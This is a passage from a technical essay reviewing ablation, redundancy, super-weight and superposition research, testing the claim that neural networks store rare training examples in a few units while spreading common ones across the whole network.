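Oddly, no group's accuracy in this table changed by even one photograph, whether the researchers removed three channels or 800. The changes listed are only rounding errors in the baselines. For landbirds on water, the change is 0.003913% at every level of removal, which is exactly the difference between 88/184 and its rounded value of 47.83%.

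Perhaps they picked channels that contribute almost nothing, such as those with the smallest weights, or perhaps the zeroing did not take effect. The slides don't describe how the units were chosen. Either way, the table can't show how removing ordinary units affects each group. A useful control would remove random sets of one to three units from the same layers, with weights of similar size, and report the full range of results. If removing random units also affected the minority several times as much as the majority, the critical units would not be special in that respect.

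How the researchers zeroed units could also matter. In a ResNet-50, batch normalisation follows each convolution and rescales its output using averages stored during training. If the mask covers only the convolution's weights, a zeroed channel can still pass on a nonzero value that is the same for every image. That value may push all images towards one label, and the images nearest the boundary would change label first. Setting the channel to its average output instead would reduce this side effect.

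The gradient rule also leaves a gap in the argument that critical units matter little to the majority. Each group has its own list of units, and the formula measures the damage on that same group. The figure of 2.15 points is therefore the effect on the majority of removing its own most sensitive units. Supporting the argument would require measuring the effect on the majority of removing the minority's critical units. The weight-size rule does remove the same units for every group, and its first removal shifted 35 landbirds on land, so that unit was not irrelevant to them.

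### The majority and "the entire network"

You et al. infer that networks memorise majority examples "on a global scale" from the small change in majority accuracy after removing a few units. None of their ablation experiments measures how widely the networks store these examples, and the bell-curve calculation predicts a small change for any group that starts at 97% accuracy, however few units support it.

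The control table doesn't show that the network stores majority examples across the whole network. Removing 3% of the units didn't change any group's accuracy, but this could be because the network stores the majority examples redundantly or because those units store nothing. Minority accuracy didn't change either, so the same reasoning would imply that minority examples are also stored across the whole network.

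## Whether common examples are encoded redundantly

The removal experiments by You and colleagues don't show whether networks store majority examples redundantly. A direct test has to remove units that carry information about an example and check whether the remaining units are enough. It also has to compare common examples with rare ones, because if networks store both equally redundantly, redundancy can't explain why networks fail on the rare ones.

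### The arithmetic of copies

Suppose a network stores the evidence for a label in several equal copies, one per unit, and damage destroys each unit independently with probability one half.

| Copies | Survivors, with typical spread | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 ± 0.5 | 1 in 2 |
| 4 | 2 ± 1 | 1 in 16 |
| 20 | 10 ± 2.2 | 1 in a million |
| 100 | 50 ± 5 | 1 in 10³⁰ |

If each unit survives independently with probability *q*, then all *k* copies are lost with probability (1 − *q*)ᵏ, and the number of survivors typically varies by √(*kq*(1 − *q*)) around its average of *kq*. When *q* = 1/2 and each label's evidence has 100 copies, damage removes about half the evidence for every label, so the same label usually still scores highest. With four copies, one label may lose all its evidence while another loses none, which can change the prediction.

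Margins complicate this test, as they do flip counts. In the earlier network of 35 units, both images have the same 20 copies of the bird evidence. But if each unit is kept with probability one half, the minority image's margin falls to zero or below about 25% of the time, while the majority image's almost never does.

The calculation also changes if a prediction needs several units at once, as in the parity code. If a random 10% of units are removed, a prediction that needs one unit survives 90% of the time, one that needs five survives 59% of the time, and one that needs 50 survives 0.5% of the time.

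### Networks that memorise everything

Most direct tests of redundancy are several years old. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, compared networks that had to memorise their training data with networks that could learn a pattern. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and shuffled the labels of a chosen fraction of the training examples. After training, they removed units in random order and tracked training accuracy, repeating this for ten random orders. (They set each removed unit's output to zero, having found that fixing it at its average did more damage.)

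All the networks started at nearly 100% training accuracy. Those trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy significantly sooner as units were removed, although a higher fraction of shuffled labels did not always speed the decline. Adding random noise to every unit gave a similar result on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Even without shuffling, among 200 networks with the same design, trained on the same CIFAR-10 photographs, the five that did best on new photographs withstood removals better than the five that did worst.

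This seems to support the storage claim, since memorised labels are fragile and learned patterns are robust. But Morcos and colleagues explain the fragility in almost the opposite way to You and colleagues, who think that memorised minority examples are fragile because they take up few units. According to Morcos and colleagues, a network that finds a pattern can use a few units and leave the others idle. Arbitrary labels have no pattern, so a network that memorises them has to use more of its units, and a random removal is more likely to hit one that it needs.

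Each account could be right about different networks. A CIFAR-10 network trained on fully shuffled labels has to memorise 50,000 of them, whereas a Waterbirds network has only 240 minority photographs and many spare units. Morcos and colleagues compared whole networks, so their results don't show which examples fail first within one network. Equal starting accuracy also doesn't guarantee equal margins.

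Their dropout experiment is more informative about whether networks store copies of information. Dropout randomly switches off a fraction of the units at each training step, so training favours redundant copies. Morcos and colleagues reasoned that a memorising network could store just enough copies to withstand the dropout fraction used in training. They trained small MNIST networks with 10%, 20% or 30% dropout, on true labels and on random ones. Both kinds of network lost little training accuracy until the fraction of units removed exceeded the dropout fraction. Beyond that point, the networks trained on random labels were much more sensitive to removals, while those trained on true labels were about equally robust at all three dropout fractions.

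So a network can store memorised labels redundantly if training rewards it. The networks with true labels had more protection than their training required, as the claim about common examples predicts. But the extra protection could come from larger margins or more idle units rather than extra copies.

### Units that matter to one class

If many units share the information about a common class, no single unit should matter much to it. Morcos and colleagues measured how selective each unit was with an index:

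selectivity = (μₘₐₓ − μᵣₑₛₜ) / (μₘₐₓ + μᵣₑₛₜ)

where μₘₐₓ is the unit's average activity on the class that excites it most, and μᵣₑₛₜ is its average activity on all the others. A score of 1 means that the unit responds to a single class. This index was a poor guide to how much the network needed the unit. On MNIST, its correlation with the damage from removing the unit was 0.095. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing selective units tended to do *less* harm.

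However, they measured damage over all classes together, and that average hides large losses in individual classes. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the experiment and measured the damage to each class. They trained one of their networks, an early convolutional network called AlexNet, to sort photographs from the Places collection into 365 kinds of scene. Removing one unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms. With 200 test photographs per class, those two classes together lost 76 correct answers, about half of the net loss across all 365 classes. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

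For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, Zhou and colleagues found that removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. They also removed units one after another, each time choosing the one whose removal most reduced accuracy on a particular class. Removing five units this way lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing random units made a negligible difference.

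The classes were well represented in training, since Places has 1.6 million training photographs, or about 4,400 per class. The researchers measured accuracy on photographs that the network had not seen, so the lost ability was general. A handful of units can therefore greatly affect accuracy on a well-represented class while barely changing average accuracy. You and colleagues saw a similar contrast between minority and majority groups, with a smaller effect, and took it as a sign of how the network stores rare examples.

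The two experiments differ in ways that make the Places classes easy to damage. A network that is right half the time on 365 kinds of scene must decide many images by small margins, since a bedroom looks much like a hotel room. Choosing units by how much their removal harms one class also finds more damaging removals than choosing them by gradient or weight size. Even so, the Places experiment rules out the idea that a network stores every common class so redundantly that no small set of units matters to it.

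A network can contain both specialised units and redundant ones. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports that some units mattered for most classes, some for particular classes and some for none. It also reports that several units sometimes represented the same feature.

### Random parts of the last layer

Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021), in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, tested redundancy more directly. They trained wide networks, kept a random subset of the units in the last hidden layer, set the others to zero and measured accuracy without retraining. They also tried to reconstruct the full layer's activity from the subset. The table gives the smallest subset that still classified almost the whole training set correctly.

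| Task | Units in the last hidden layer | Units needed |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, odd or even digit | 512 | about 50 |
| CIFAR-10, 10 classes | 512 | about 100 |
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes | 1,024 | about 200 |

A random subset of this size was also enough to reconstruct the rest of the layer almost perfectly, and the remaining error looked like independent noise. Doimo and colleagues call such a subset a clone and count roughly five to ten in each of these layers. Above the critical size, the gap between the subset's error on new images and its limit shrank in proportion to 1/√*w*, where *w* is the number of units kept. Averaging *w* independent noisy measurements reduces their error at the same rate, so this pattern is what we would expect if extra units repeat existing information instead of adding any.

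This is good evidence of redundancy, but the network doesn't seem to reserve it for common examples. On CIFAR-10, random subsets of 128 units eventually reached exactly zero training error, so they classified even the atypical photographs correctly. If four of the 512 units had held everything the network had memorised about one atypical photograph, a random 128 would have missed all four about 32% of the time, and the network would then probably have got that photograph wrong. At least in the last hidden layer, many different sets of units must therefore have held enough information to classify the atypical examples too.

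However, the result applies only to the last hidden layer. Every unit there depends on the same earlier layers, so 512 redundant units could all rely on a few units in those layers. Doimo and colleagues also used equally common classes and no misleading backgrounds, so their atypical photographs are not quite like photographs of waterbirds in a forest.

Clones appeared only when training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and continued until the network made no errors on its training data. In the CIFAR-10 network, the clones finished forming only after the full network had stopped making training errors. The researchers found no clones in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, which still misclassified about 8% of its training photographs. Its last hidden layer had 8,192 units, four times the usual number, but even a random half of them was not enough to reconstruct the rest.

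The second condition is a problem for the argument by You and colleagues. Their Waterbirds network misclassified 231 of its 4,795 training photographs, so by this standard it may not have had clones of anything, including its majority examples.

### Redundancy for some tasks and not others

In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) took networks trained to classify ImageNet photographs and tested how much of the last hidden layer was needed for a new task. They trained a simple classifier on the outputs of a random subset of the layer's units. For a ResNet-50, which has 2,048 units in that layer, a classifier using a random 20% of them came within 5% of the full layer's accuracy on CIFAR-10. Different random subsets did about equally well, so the useful information was not confined to one part of the layer.

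Retraining makes this a weaker test than the one by Doimo and colleagues. It shows that the remaining units contain enough information for a new classifier, but the original network might have failed without the missing units. The test is still useful for comparing tasks. The table shows how much of the layer the researchers could discard while keeping 90% of the full layer's accuracy.

| New task | Classes | Discarded, ResNet-50 | Discarded, range over six networks |
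|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 90% | 70–95% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 50% | 50–80% |
| Flowers | 102 | 20% | 20–80% |
| Cat and dog breeds | 37 | 90% | 70–95% |

Nanda and colleagues suggest that tasks with more classes need more units, which fits three of the rows well. It fits the breeds less well, because they need no more of the layer than CIFAR-10 does, despite having nearly four times as many classes. One possible reason is that ImageNet's 1,000 classes include more than a hundred dog breeds and hardly any flowers. If so, networks encode what they saw often in training more redundantly than what they saw rarely, as the storage claim predicts. But the tasks differ in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence. A better test would hold the task fixed and vary only how many flowers the network saw in its original training.

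The same researchers also used the Gini index, a measure of inequality, to track how unevenly accuracy was spread across classes as they removed more units. The index rose for every network and task, because a few classes accounted for most of the lost accuracy. The classifier's predictions also became less varied, which suggests that it was choosing from a smaller set of labels.

This is close to the breakdown needed to test the storage claim, but Nanda and colleagues did not sort the classes by how common they were in training. Every class in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 has the same number of training photographs, so frequency can't explain why some classes were damaged more than others, at least in the new task. The most damaged classes may have been the ones most easily confused with others. Since damage can be unequal even when no class is rare, a study of rare classes would have to subtract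 this effect before attributing any damage to rarity.

### Single weights that a language model can't do without

The results hardest to reconcile with storage across "the entire network" come from language models. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that setting one particular weight to zero left Llama-7B, which has about seven billion weights, unable to produce meaningful text. Its accuracy on test questions fell to the level of guessing, and its perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose about a thousandfold. Removing 7,000 other unusually large weights, some larger than this one, did only slight damage.

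Yu and colleagues call these weights super weights. Apple's *The Super Weight*, a post about the research, lists between one and six of them in each of nine models, usually in an early layer. A super weight produces one extremely large activation, which keeps the same size and position through later layers whatever the prompt. This activation lowers the probability of very common words such as "the". Without it, those words take probability away from the words that carry meaning.

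Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) confirmed and extended this effect in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*. They zeroed the published super weights in five models, and all five collapsed. In OLMo-7B, perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024. Accuracy on four-choice science questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%, so a model that can no longer produce coherent text may still pick out many right answers. They found no effect in five other models, where they had chosen weights by size alone, and they conclude that size isn't enough to identify a super weight.

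In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) searched for critical units instead of single weights and found them in all 21 language models they tested. Removing four units from the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B raised its perplexity from about 18 to 1.6 million. Subramanian and colleagues had found no effect in the base version of this model, so their null result probably reflects how they chose the weights. Qin and colleagues also asked a 70-billion-parameter model for the capital of France while removing three units one after another. The probability of "Paris" was 0.74 after one removal, 0.46 after two and 0.000005 after three.

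Removing three units was enough to wipe out a language model's answer about the capital of France, which must be among the most common facts in its training data. This shouldn't happen on a plain reading of the storage claim, which holds that common examples are spread across so many units that losing three makes no difference. Rarity doesn't explain why these units matter either, because Qin and colleagues found the same critical units from any text of more than ten tokens (words or pieces of words). *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) reports a similar collapse in models that handle both images and text. In one of them, the same four units were critical whatever kind of object the image showed, and removing equal numbers of random units had a negligible effect.

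A network can look highly redundant under random removal and still have a fatal weak point, because three critical units among millions will almost always survive a small amount of random damage. The experiments by Doimo and colleagues and by Nanda and colleagues all used random subsets, so a targeted search of the same networks might have found weak points too.

Super weights don't seem to *store* common examples, so their importance is compatible with the storage claim. If an activation is the same for every prompt, it can't help the model distinguish one prompt from another, so it can't hold the fact that Paris is the capital of France. It is more like a power supply, which a computer needs to read its files but which doesn't contain them. After a super weight is removed, the knowledge could still be spread redundantly over the remaining billions of weights, but the model would be unable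 to use it.

Another experiment by Subramanian and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They trained OLMo-1B on science questions but let only a chosen set of weights change. Training the largest weights lowered accuracy from 61% to about 26%, which is close to guessing, while training 4,096 random weights in the same layers raised it to 64%. The weights that the model depends on most were a poor place to store new information, although most of the large weights in that experiment had not been shown to be super weights.

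But the reply also weakens the claim that rare examples are stored in a few units. If a common fact can depend on a unit that doesn't store it, so can a rare example. To show that a critical unit stores minority photographs, You and colleagues would at least have to show that its output on those photographs differs from its output on others.

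## Why training might store rare examples differently

Removal experiments leave several explanations open, so it matters what theory predicts about training. If gradient descent, the procedure that trains almost all neural networks, tended to put rare examples into a few units, ambiguous results like those on Waterbirds would be more credible. There are good theoretical reasons to expect gradient descent to memorise rare examples. The reasons to expect it to store them in only a few units are much weaker, and work on how networks represent rare features suggests the opposite.

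### How examples push on shared weights

At each step, gradient descent changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The change is the sum of the contributions from each training example, so contributions in the same direction reinforce one another.

Take 1,000 photographs of birds, 950 with the usual background for their label and 50 with the opposite one. A very simple network has one weight for the background. It also has one private weight per photograph, which responds to a detail found in no other photograph, such as a particular arrangement of leaves. If *p* is the probability that the network gives to the right label, each photograph pushes on the weights it uses with strength 1 − *p*. Training then goes through three stages:

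1. At the start, *p* is 0.5 for every photograph. The 950 push the background weight up and the 50 push it down, for a net push of 450. Each private weight gets a push of only 0.5, so the background weight grows 900 times as fast.
2. The background weight stops growing when the two groups balance. This happens when *p* is 0.95 for the ordinary photographs and 0.05 for the exceptions, because 950 × 0.05 and 50 × 0.95 both equal 47.5.
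3. Each exception now pushes on its private weight with strength 0.95, compared with 0.05 for an ordinary photograph. The private weights of the exceptions grow until the network gets those photographs right. Their push on the background weight then fades, and the background weight starts to rise again.

The network ends up memorising the exceptions, and it relies on the background more than it did at stage 2. But each memory occupies a single weight only because the example gives each photograph one unique detail. A real photograph has thousands of details, and these three stages don't determine how many units respond to them.

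Maini and colleagues measured such pushes in the ResNet-9 they trained on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the labels wrong. In each layer, they computed one gradient from the clean examples and another from the mislabelled ones. The two gradients were about the same size, so a mislabelled example contributed roughly nine times as much as a clean one. The gradients also pointed in nearly opposite directions. Their cosine similarity, which is −1 for exact opposites and 0 for unrelated directions, was below −0.75 in every layer for most of the time between the 10th and 30th passes through the data.

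Maini and colleagues say the network learned the mislabelled examples during those passes. But their accuracy curves show that it had learned few of them before the 30th pass, so the measurements seem to reflect something like the balance at stage 2.

At such a balance, the two gradients have to be nearly equal and opposite, however the examples are grouped, because their sum is close to zero. Maini and colleagues did find that the total gradient was much smaller than either part. A random tenth of the clean examples could oppose the other nine tenths in the same way, though both gradients would probably be smaller. Comparing the mislabelled examples with a random tenth would show how much of the effect comes from the wrong labels.

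The opposition is still evidence about storage. If the gradients from mislabelled examples fell mostly on a few units and those from clean examples fell on the rest, their cosine similarity would be close to zero. A value below −0.75 means that both gradients fell largely on the same weights. As Maini and colleagues note, a whole-layer figure can't show whether the gradients conflict at every unit. Separate units could also have developed later, once the network began to fit the wrong labels.

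They repeated the comparison of gradient sizes for atypical examples, using data with no wrong labels. The atypical examples were about 1,000 photographs in CIFAR-10 (2% of the training data) and 5,000 digits in MNIST (8%). Again, they contributed about as much gradient in total as all the typical examples. Rare, correctly labelled examples can therefore strongly influence training, but that influence reached every layer.

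### Why memorising exceptions can be cheaper

The example of 1,000 photographs above included backgrounds and details unique to each photograph, but left out the birds themselves. A feature such as the shape of the bill indicates the right label on any background, so training on either group moves its weight in the same direction. We might therefore expect the network to end up relying on the bill.

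Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, explain why a large network trained to classify photographs of birds may rely on the background instead of the bird. A network with many more weights than training examples can fit the data in many ways, and gradient descent tends towards solutions with small weights. If the bird is often hard to make out, a network that relies on it has to memorise every unclear photograph, whereas one that relies on the background has to memorise only the photographs where the background doesn't match the type of bird. This may need smaller weights overall.

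Their linear model makes the comparison exact. Each example has a label *y* and a spurious attribute *a*, both either +1 or −1, and its input has three parts:

- a core feature, equal to *y* plus random noise
- a spurious feature, equal to *a* plus much weaker noise
- *N* noise features, unrelated to anything, which play the part of private details

When *N* is large, gradient descent approaches (apart from an overall scale) the smallest set of weights **w** that gives every training example a margin of at least 1:

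minimise ‖**w**‖² subject to *y*ᵢ(**w** · **x**ᵢ) ≥ 1 for every example *i*

The noise features of any two examples are almost uncorrelated. Training can therefore raise the margin of one example by adding a multiple of that example's noise vector to the weights, with almost no effect on other examples. If the noise vectors have length 1, raising a margin by α adds α² to the squared norm of the weights.

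Take the 950 ordinary photographs and 50 exceptions again. Suppose the background is perfectly clear and the noise in the core feature has a variance of 1.

A network that uses only the background can give it a weight of 1. Every ordinary photograph then has a margin of 1 and doesn't need to be memorised. Each exception has a margin of −1, so the network has to raise it by 2, which adds 4 to the total. With 50 exceptions, the total is 1 + 50 × 4 = 201.

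A network that uses only the bird can also give it a weight of 1, but half of all the photographs then fall short of the required margin. The average squared shortfall is 0.5, so the total is 1 + 1,000 × 0.5 = 501. Changing the weight on the bird can't bring this below about 460. Memorising 50 exceptions adds much less to the total than memorising hundreds of unclear birds. Sagawa and colleagues prove this more generally. The total grows with the number of minority examples when a network uses the spurious feature, and with the size of the whole training set when it uses only the core feature.

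The solution with the lowest total cost, about 138, puts a weight of 0.83 on the background and 0.46 on the bird. The table compares this solution's errors on new photographs with those of a network that has no noise features and so can't memorise anything.

| Network and training | Errors, usual background | Errors, opposite background |
|---|---|---|
| No noise features, standard training | under 1% | 68% |
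| No noise features, both groups weighted equally | 16% | 16% |
| Many noise features, either kind of training | under 1% | 79% |

Giving the rare group more weight works well for the small network but makes no difference to the large one. Once the large network fits every example, its solution depends only on the margins it must reach, and the extra weight doesn't change those margins.

The table also shows that memorisation is only part of the problem. The small network memorises no exceptions, but with standard training it still gets 68% of the new ones wrong, because relying on the background is the best way to be right on average. The ability to memorise adds 11 percentage points to that error rate. Sagawa and colleagues likewise found that standard training gave poor worst-group accuracy whether the network was large or small.

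Their main experiments therefore gave each group equal total weight. On CelebA, their smallest network misclassified 25.6% of new photographs in its worst group. Wider networks fitted all the training photographs but misclassified more than 60% of new ones in their worst group. On Waterbirds, they trained a linear classifier on random combinations of features from an existing network. Error in the worst group was lowest, at 26.6%, with 90 combinations, and was at least 42.4% with enough combinations to fit all the training data. In simulations, the harm from larger models disappeared when the groups were the same size or when random noise replaced the spurious feature, as the argument above predicts.

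Sagawa and colleagues prove that a large enough linear model will misclassify at least two thirds of the examples in its worst group, but they assume at least 2,000 majority examples for every minority example. The ratio in Waterbirds is about 19 to 1, so their result doesn't cover it.

This model predicts that bringing the margin to zero requires removing far more units for a rare example than for an ordinary one, even though their margins are similar. In the mixed solution, a typical exception gets −0.83 from the background, +0.46 from the bird and +1.37 from the noise features, for a margin of 1. Removing the bird feature, which helps more than any other single feature, still leaves a margin of 0.54. If there are 10,000 noise features, bringing the margin to zero then takes a hundred or more further removals, even when the most important features are removed first. A typical ordinary photograph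 has a margin of 1.29, all of it from the background and the bird, so two removals are enough.

This reversal is partly an artefact of how the model represents its input. A real network may have many units that respond to forest, rather than one. Rotating the noise features so that each photograph's noise vector lies along a single axis would not change the training objective or any prediction, but removing one feature would then erase one memory. The argument from the training objective gives a good reason to expect a large network to memorise exceptions, but it has no bearing on how many units hold them.

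### When memorisation harms accuracy

In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025) used a similar model to study when memorisation makes a network worse on new examples. They made the spurious feature five times as large, so that gradient descent would learn it sooner, and matched it to the label in 90% of training examples.

Without noise features, the network learned the spurious feature first and got the majority right. The remaining errors then pushed it towards the core feature, and it eventually did well on new minority examples too. With noise features, it memorised the minority examples instead. Once it had fitted them, little error remained to push it towards the core feature, so it kept relying on the spurious one. Bayat and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions and with enough data, such a network's predictions on new examples depend only on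 the spurious attribute.

In their experiment, memorisation makes the difference because the core feature is clear enough to fit all the training data by itself. In the table above, the core feature is noisy, and most of the errors occur without any memorisation. How much memorisation harms a minority group therefore depends partly on how well the network could otherwise have recognised that group.

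Bayat and colleagues also estimated with-and-without scores for real Waterbirds photographs, using an approximation that avoids retraining the network for each photograph. Under standard training, minority groups had higher scores than majority groups. This supports the view that standard training memorises more of the minority, although the scores don't show where in the network that memorisation is stored.

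This account competes with the claim that minority examples generalise badly because few units store them. According to Bayat and colleagues, the harm comes from fitting each example by details unique to it, which removes the error that would have led the network to learn something more useful. The network would stop learning from the minority in this way even if it spread each memory over thousands of units.

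Memorisation sometimes does little harm. Bayat and colleagues trained linear models on data with slightly wrong target values, and varied the strength of the details unique to each example. When these details were weak, the model learned the true pattern and used the details only to fit the remaining errors, so it still did well on new data. When they were ten times as strong, the model relied on them instead of learning part of the pattern, and did worse on new data.

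Vitaly Feldman goes further with his long-tail argument that memorisation can be necessary for the best accuracy. As Maini and colleagues summarise it, many training sets contain a large share of examples whose features occur only once. If similar examples turn up later, a network that did not memorise the single training example will get them wrong.

Suppose that 20% of all photographs belong to 10,000 rare types, each making up one photograph in 50,000. In a training set of 50,000 photographs, about 3,700 of these types appear exactly once, and those types account for about 7.4% of new photographs. If a network can recognise them only by memorising their single training examples, then a network that doesn't memorise those examples would be up to 7.4 percentage points less accurate.

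In the linear models, a private detail, meaning one that identifies a single training example, never helps with another example, so memorising it is useless for new photographs. In Feldman's argument, the detail is rare but reappears in the next example of the same type. Real minority groups probably contain both kinds of detail. Memorising a waterbird among bamboo may help a network classify the next such photograph, but memorising a scratch on the lens will not.

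Ideally, a network would memorise rare examples and ignore mislabelled ones, but the two can look alike during training. In *A Tale Of Two Long Tails*, D'souza, Nussbaum and colleagues (2021) built versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in which 60% of the examples were typical, 20% were atypical and 20% had shuffled labels. They tracked the probability the network gave each example's training label. With unaltered photographs, the probabilities for atypical and mislabelled examples increasingly overlapped, and by the end of training they no longer distinguished the two groups. When the researchers randomly flipped and cropped the photographs, the network became more confident in the labels of atypical examples, while its confidence in the labels of mislabelled ones stayed low for most of training.

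How far results on mislabelled examples apply to rare ones may depend on how the network is trained. A network that sees the same unaltered images repeatedly may have to fit both kinds in the same way. If the images vary, a rare but correctly labelled example seems to give the network something it can learn.

### Why rare features may share units

The theory that points the other way starts from a shortage of space. A feature, in this work, is any property of the input that a network might represent, such as a floppy ear or a mention of a particular person. There are probably far more useful features than units. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied how a small network copes with this, using a model that compresses a list of features and then tries to reconstruct it:

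**h** = *W***x**

**x**′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ**h** + **b**)

L = Σₓ Σᵢ *I*ᵢ (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ)²

Here **x** lists the values of *n* features, and the hidden layer **h** has *m* dimensions, with *m* smaller than *n*. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, **b** contains an adjustable offset for each output, and *I*ᵢ is the importance of feature *i*. Each feature is zero most of the time and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Column *i* of *W* is the direction that represents feature *i* in the hidden layer.

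Elhage and colleagues trained this model with five features of differing importance and two hidden dimensions. When all five features were usually active, the model gave the two most important ones a dimension each and left out the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it represented four features in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, with their directions arranged like the corners of a pentagon. They call it superposition when a network represents more features than it has dimensions.

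The pentagon works as long as features rarely occur together. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart. If feature 1 alone has the value 1, the five readings before any correction are:

| Feature | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |

ReLU removes the negative readings, and an offset of −0.31 removes the small positive ones. Only feature 1 is left, at a reduced value that the model can partly restore by making the vectors longer. But if features 1 and 3 are both active, each has a reading of 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, while feature 2, which lies between them, has a reading of 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62. After the offset, the only feature in the output is feature 2, which isn't in the input. If each feature is active 5% of the time, this interference is tolerable, because when one feature is active, the others are all inactive 81% of the time.

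Elhage and colleagues measure how much of the hidden layer a feature has to itself by its dimensionality:

*D*ᵢ = ‖*W*ᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (*Ŵ*ᵢ · *W*ⱼ)²

where *Ŵ*ᵢ is *W*ᵢ rescaled to length 1. A feature with its own dimension scores 1, each member of an opposite pair scores 1/2, and each feature in the pentagon scores 2/5. A feature that the model leaves out scores 0.

In most of these experiments, all the features became rarer together, so they don't compare common and rare features within one network. The exception is an experiment in which Elhage and colleagues started with five equally important features arranged in a pentagon, each active 5% of the time, and changed the frequency of only one. The other four moved away from that feature when it became more common and closer to it when it became rarer. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the best solution left it out and arranged the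 other four as two opposite pairs.

Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, found the same tendency on a larger scale. They trained the model on 10,000 features, the most common about six times as frequent as the rarest. As they widened the hidden layer, the model tended to represent the common features first and the rare ones last. Among the represented features, the more common ones took up more dimensions and had less interference. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the same rule informally, saying that common features tend to get cleaner directions and that packing rare ones together does less harm.

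The storage claim is right in one sense, because rare features do get less of the network. But they get a small share of dimensions that other features also use, rather than a few units of their own.

### What sharing means for removals

Another version of the model by Elhage and colleagues is closer to the removal experiments because it applies ReLU to each hidden unit as well as to the output. They gave it ten features and five units. When the features were active at least half the time, each unit represented one feature, but when they were active at most 4% of the time, each feature corresponded to a pair of units. Five units form ten pairs, so each feature had its own pair and each unit belonged to four pairs.

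Rare features therefore used two units each and common features only one, which is the reverse of the storage claim. As in the parity code, using more units made the information easier to damage. If an experimenter removes one of the five units at random, a feature with its own unit is lost with probability 1/5, while a feature that needs a pair is damaged with probability 2/5. The pair's remaining unit is also used by three other features, so it can't identify any of them alone.

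If real networks worked like this, rare cases would be easily damaged even though they weren't stored in just a few units. Removing one unit would also damage several unrelated rare features at once, which an experimenter could look for. But the evidence from this version is limited, because it compares separate networks trained on either common or rare features. Elhage and colleagues also trained 1,000 networks for each setting and show the best, and they say it is unclear how far the results apply to real models.

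Superposition might also explain some of a network's sensitivity to small changes in its input. Elhage and colleagues found that as superposition increased, their models became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial examples. The vulnerability wasn't confined to the rarest features, because an attacker can disturb any feature, including the most important one, through the features that overlap with it.

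### Single examples in superposition

A network can also treat a whole training example as a feature. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, trained the compression model on limited sets of examples, whereas Elhage and colleagues had used an endless supply of new ones. The data had 10,000 features, each active 0.1% of the time, and the model had only two hidden dimensions.

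With small training sets, the feature directions had no visible pattern, but the training examples formed a regular polygon in the hidden layer, with one example at each corner. The model had stored individual examples in superposition. With large training sets, it represented five of the features as a pentagon and barely represented the other 9,995. With training sets of intermediate size, the pattern was messy, and the error on new data was higher than with small or large sets.

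The independent researcher Adam Jermyn repeated the experiment and found the same regimes, although the change to general features came at about 20,000 examples instead of 5,000. He also varied how rare the features were and found that the model began to learn general features once each one appeared roughly ten times in the training set. This pattern was less clear in models with more hidden dimensions.

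Jermyn also repeated one example in a training set of 30,000. With five copies, the model stored that example in place of one of its five general features, alongside the other four. A memorised example and general features can therefore share the same two units, and removing either unit would damage both the example and the features.

*paper superposition memorization and double descent*, a LessWrong post about the work, describes a single training example as, by definition, the rarest possible feature. If real networks follow the toy models, memorised examples should be the items most likely to share units with others. That would be hard to reconcile with a small set of units reserved for rare examples.

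### Whether the accounts conflict

Work on superposition mostly concerns rare features rather than rare examples, and a rare example can consist entirely of common features. Only 56 Waterbirds training photographs show a waterbird on land, but 1,113 show a waterbird and 3,554 show a land background. Likewise, CelebA has 1,387 blond men but 24,267 people with blond hair and 68,261 men. A network that represents only the bird and the background has no rare feature to store, so superposition gives no particular reason to expect it to store the rare photographs differently.

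The prediction applies only if the network has a feature for the rare combination or for the individual photograph. Both accounts can then be true of the same network. Gradient descent memorises the exceptions because that is easier than learning to recognise difficult birds, and it stores those memories in shared dimensions because they are almost never needed together. Neither account requires a special set of units for the minority, although some language models do have units that act mainly on rare words.

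The theories' predictions could still differ from the results of a removal experiment, because the theories describe directions in a layer rather than units. In the toy model without ReLU in the hidden layer, rotating that layer and its weights together leaves every output unchanged. A feature at one corner of the pentagon can lie exactly along one unit and use only that unit, but after a small rotation it uses both. The number of units a feature uses therefore has no particular meaning in this model.

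Applying a ReLU to each unit removes this freedom. Most channels in a ResNet-50 pass through a ReLU, so counting channels is reasonable, but a feature can still involve several channels, and one channel can serve several features. A low flip count might mean that a few channels store an example, or that the example's direction happens to lie close to a few channels that also serve many other features.

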